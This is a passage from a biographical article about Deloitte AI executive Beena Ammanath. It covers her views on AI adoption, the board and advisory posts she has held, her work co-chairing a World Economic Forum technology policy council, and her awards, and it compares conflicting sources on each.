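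The point about scale is a good one, but it doesn't justify a standard of 100%. No specialist meets that standard, and a hospital that insisted on it would never use AI, even where patients wait months for an appointment. Ammanath says she loves that AI in medicine can give people better access to care. It would make more sense to compare an AI tool with the care patients get now, and to require it to be much better because its errors repeat.

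She also thinks companies waste agents by fitting them into processes designed for people. After seeing about 15 stands at CES showing robots with human-like hands, she wondered why a machine that only picks things up should have five fingers when something like an octopus might work better. She thinks a company makes the same mistake when it adds an agent to its old expenses process without first asking which steps and jobs still make sense. She expects this change to be slow because companies can adopt AI only as fast as their culture allows, and in a recent profile by The Female Quotient she called it a "decades-long reorganization of how we work". She advises individuals to try AI on low-stakes tasks they would normally do themselves and compare the results.

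Deloitte's profiles differ on her present duties. One lists her as leading the institute and "Trustworthy Tech Ethics", which matches the wider brief she described on Modern CTO, where she talked about asking a colleague in quantum computing, before companies widely used the technology, how it could go wrong. The profiles on Deloitte's US and global sites instead list her as leading the institute, the Deloitte AI Academy and Deloitte's AI Incubator. These are almost certainly current, since they name both her books while the ethics profile names only the one from 2022, and CES also mentioned the Incubator in January 2026. Deloitte now introduces her as someone who bridges "cutting-edge technology and real-world business impact", and the word "ethics" no longer appears in her profile. She may have handed the ethics work to someone else, or Deloitte may have stopped mentioning it.

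## Board seats, advisory posts and awards

Ammanath has held more than a dozen outside posts since 2015, not counting her seat on ChickTech's board. In most of them she could only give advice, without the power of a company director or charity trustee to vote on budgets and help remove a chief executive. Her biographies call nearly all of these posts "boards", so the word doesn't reliably show how much power she had.

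Stackforce is the only source with dates for most of the posts, and it conflicts with Deloitte's current profile on whether two of them have ended.

| Organisation | Role | Years on Stackforce | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SourceThought | Board member | 2015–2016 | Past |
| Cal Poly, computer engineering | Industrial advisory board | 2016–2019 | Past |
| Predii | Board member | 2017–2018 | Past |
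| iguazio | Board member | 2017–2018 | Past |
| Cal Poly College of Engineering | Dean's advisory board | 2019–2024 | Unclear: Deloitte lists it as current |
| AnitaB.org | Trustee | 2021 onwards | Current as of May 2026 |
| World Economic Forum technology policy council | Co-chair | 2022–2024 | Past |
| AACSB | Innovation committee | 2023–2024 | Past |
| Centre for Trustworthy Technology | Board member | 2023–2025 | Unclear: Deloitte lists it as current |
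| National Medal of Technology and Innovation | Nomination evaluation committee | 2024–2025 | Past |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Editorial advisory board | Not listed | Probably past |

Deloitte seems to have revised its list fairly recently, because it puts the medal committee in the past, while the biography from Indiaspora, a network for the Indian diaspora, still describes her as serving on it. The revised list keeps Cal Poly and the Centre as current. But an editor can easily miss an outdated line, whereas somebody has to enter an end date on a CV deliberately, so Stackforce is slightly more likely to be right.

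### Start-ups

The start-ups all worked close to her field. SourceThought, which she joined while at GE, made software that let analysts clean and combine data on Hadoop without programming. Predii used data to help repair and maintain equipment, a problem she knew from GE, and iguazio sold a platform for analysing data as it arrives.

Stackforce calls her a board member at all three. Analytics India Magazine lists her as "Board Member and Advisor" for five start-ups (Flerish, Predii, iguazio, CliniVantage and ProjectileX) without separating the two roles. In 2019, HPE mentioned Flerish as one of "several boards" she served on, but its other example was Cal Poly's industrial advisory board, which only gives advice.

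Most of these seats were probably advisory too. A young company's directors are usually its founders and investors, and there is no sign that she was either. She also stayed only about a year each at SourceThought, Predii and iguazio. Executives often lend start-ups their expertise and names in this way, but that doesn't show that she helped to run one.

### Engineering and business schools

Ammanath sat on the computer engineering board at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo, a university with more than 6,000 engineering students. The board advises the programme's director and teachers on how well their courses prepare students for work. Ammanath had hired data and software staff for years, so she could tell them what employers looked for. In 2019 she moved to the group that advises the dean of the engineering college.

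Ammanath served on a committee that looked for new ideas in business education for AACSB, which accredits business schools. Indiaspora's biography incorrectly describes this as a seat on AACSB's board, which would have been a much more senior post.

Deloitte's profile is the only source for her position at *MIT Sloan Management Review*, a journal that presents business research to managers. The journal's page, *MIT SMR Editorial Advisory Board*, did not list her in February 2025. She may well have joined later that year or early in 2026, since *MIT Sloan Management Review Board Members Blast ‘Impulsive’ Decision To Shut Down* (Ethier, 2026) reports that the school re-formed the board less than a year before May 2026.

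The board's members advised the editors on new formats and helped the journal reach readers, but they had no say in whether it survived. In May 2026 the school's dean announced that the school would stop publishing the 67-year-old journal, with a last issue planned for September. Stuart Hart, another member, told Ethier that the board had met a couple of times and that nobody had hinted at a closure. He described the latest meeting as "very positive" and still hoped protests might reverse the decision. Deloitte's profile lists Ammanath's seat on the board, but the journal has since closed if the school kept to its plan.

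### AnitaB.org

AnitaB.org's *Our Board* lists Ammanath as one of 20 trustees, with Angela Tucci as chair. The nonprofit works to recruit, retain and advance women in technology, and runs the Grace Hopper Celebration, a large annual conference for women in computing. According to Stackforce, Ammanath joined the board in 2021 and has served on its technology and international committees.

Ammanath's position as one of AnitaB.org's 20 trustees is the best documented of her current posts and the one that most clearly carries authority, since a nonprofit's trustees are responsible for its money and leadership. It also fits her concern with keeping women in technical jobs. AnitaB.org has paid staff and an established conference, so she may be able to do more for women in technology there than through the much smaller Humans For AI, though what she has done as a trustee is not on record.

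### The World Economic Forum's technology policy council

Ammanath co-chaired the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on technology policy with Aaron Maniam, a Singaporean official who later moved to Oxford. The councils are groups of experts that the Forum describes as a "brain trust" for leaders in government, business and civil society, and they have no power to make policy.

The Forum uses three names for this council. Its web page has the full name, *Global Future Council on the Future of Technology Policy*. The cover of the council's white paper, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Policy* (2024), omits "Policy", and the paper's list of contributors omits "the Future of".

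The white paper came out in October 2024 and names Ammanath as co-chair, above 18 members from companies, universities and governments. How much of it she wrote is unknown. It offers eight "guideposts" for anyone making technology policy:

- innovation and economic growth
- shared values, consumer protection and harm mitigation
- choice and competition
- national security and global competitiveness
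- rules that work across borders
- regulation in proportion to risk
- principles built in from the start
- evidence

The guidepost on risk is close to what Ammanath had told Modern CTO. It advises regulators to consider what a technology is for, how much its users depend on it and how badly it could hurt people, and then to concentrate on the riskiest cases. The paper discusses prohibition more readily than she did, and compares some limits on technology to the ban on smoking in aircraft. But that ban covers one use of tobacco in one place, so it fits her view that governments should regulate uses instead of banning technologies.

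The guideposts often conflict, and the paper does not rank them. It argues that policymakers can sometimes avoid a trade-off, for example by requiring clear labels on technology, which would make people safer and might create a market for safer products. Labels can work when the buyer bears the risk, as with a home camera that might leak video. They do much less for a job applicant screened by a company's AI, because the applicant didn't choose the software and can't switch to a better one.

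The paper concludes that "the age of governance by blueprints, template and defined plans is clearly over", but several of its own examples of good policy are detailed laws, including the EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act. Governments probably need rules they can revise, but companies still need to know what the rules are.

Before she co-chaired the council, Ammanath also wrote a November 2021 article for the Forum on the benefits and drawbacks of virtual assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Her author page on the Forum's Japanese site, which includes the article, lists her as a board member of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, part of the Forum's network of technology centres. The Centre brings together governments, companies and researchers to make technologies such as AI and quantum computing more trustworthy. It is unclear whether its board governs the Centre or only advises it.

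### Judging the National Medal of Technology and Innovation

The National Medal of Technology and Innovation is the US government's highest award for technology. Its first winners, in 1985, included the Apple founders Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak. The US Patent and Trademark Office runs the programme, and its slides for prospective nominators, *National Medal of Technology and Innovation Nomination Process* (Stewart, 2024), list Ammanath among the 12 members of the committee that assesses nominations. Four of the other members had won the medal themselves, and another, Telle Whitney, co-founded AnitaB.org.

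Anyone can nominate a person, a team of up to four or a company. The committee considers how the work has benefited the economy, the environment, society or the technical workforce, and what obstacles the nominee overcame. Increasing workforce diversity, a subject Ammanath knew well, can count in a nominee's favour.

The committee's duties are "solely advisory in nature", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). It recommends winners to a senior official, who passes recommendations to the president for a decision. The commerce secretary used to do this, but the head of the patent office took over in September 2023, according to the Federal Register's *National Medal of Technology and Innovation Nomination Evaluation Committee Meeting* (2024).

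The committee met in private on 26 September 2024. The USPTO's *National Medal of Technology and Innovation (NMTI)* reports that the White House honoured nine people and two companies on 3 January 2025. Ammanath probably helped to assess them, but the committee releases no minutes, so outsiders can't tell whom she supported. Members normally serve three years, but Stackforce lists her as leaving after one, and no source gives a reason.

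### Awards

Eight awards stand out in Ammanath's biographies, and seven of them date from 2016 to 2019, before Deloitte opened its AI Institute and before she published her book *Trustworthy AI*. Three of the eight were for her work in data or technology, one was for both that work and her support for other women, and one was for her writing. It is unclear what the other three were for. Judging by their names, five of the eight were for women only, but they were not necessarily given for helping other women.

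Ammanath received two awards in 2016. One was the Analytics 50, which Analytics India Magazine attributes to CIO.com and Drexel University, and which Fairygodboss described as a list of the country's top 50 analytics innovators. The other was the World Women Leadership Congress's Women Super Achiever Award, according to her publisher, Simon & Schuster. Fairygodboss also mentioned a Forbes article that profiled her among eight women in analytics.

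In 2017 Women in Technology International (WITI) inducted her into its Hall of Fame, probably the most selective of these honours. WITI chooses five women a year from around the world for contributions to science and technology that improve society, according to the Women in Academia Report's *Two Women Academics Inducted* (2019). AIwire's *IBM Inventor Lisa Seacat DeLuca To Be Inducted* (2017) describes DeLuca, another of that year's inductees, as the most prolific female inventor in IBM's history. Ammanath's work at GE is harder for an outsider to judge than DeLuca's patents, which are public and easy to count, because most of it went into a platform that many people built.

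The San Francisco Business Times also named her one of the most influential women in Bay Area business that year. Thinkers50's profile of her calls the paper the "San Francisco Times", apparently by mistake.

The Alameda County Women's Hall of Fame inducted Ammanath in 2018 in its science, technology and engineering category. It seems to pick one woman per category, as it did in all eight categories in Alameda County's *2017 Women's Hall of Fame*. The county praised Ammanath's work on AI and data, her mentoring and her support for women returning to work, so this is the one award that clearly covers both her technical work and her efforts to help others.

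The business school at the University of California, Berkeley, honoured her the same year. Thinkers50 calls the award "Fisher-WITI: Leading Women in Analytics", while Analytics India Magazine lists "Woman of the Year in Business Analytics". These are almost certainly the same honour. The first name is safer because it is more specific and suggests several winners, while the second implies only one.

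In 2019 she won the Technology Playmaker of the Year award in the business leader category. In its announcement, her employer, HPE, praised both her reputation in AI and data and her charitable work, but this praise is weak evidence of what the judges valued.

In 2025, Thinkers50, a London organisation that ranks management thinkers, put Ammanath on its Radar list. The list draws on nominations and has 30 "up-and-coming thinkers" in its current edition (Thinkers50, 2026). Ammanath had worked with data for about three decades by then, but she was fairly new to writing management books. The founders of Thinkers50 praised her for "unpicking the thorny issues around the ethical implementation of technology" and for giving leaders practical guidance. The Radar listing is the only one of the eight awards that clearly recognises her work on AI ethics.

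She was also shortlisted for Thinkers50's 2025 Digital Thinking Award, alongside the AI researcher Daniela Rus and the business professor Ethan Mollick. Thinkers50's *Distinguished achievement awards* lists Hamilton Mann as the winner. There is no sign that she received a new award in 2026, though the IT History Society listed her in its online database that March.
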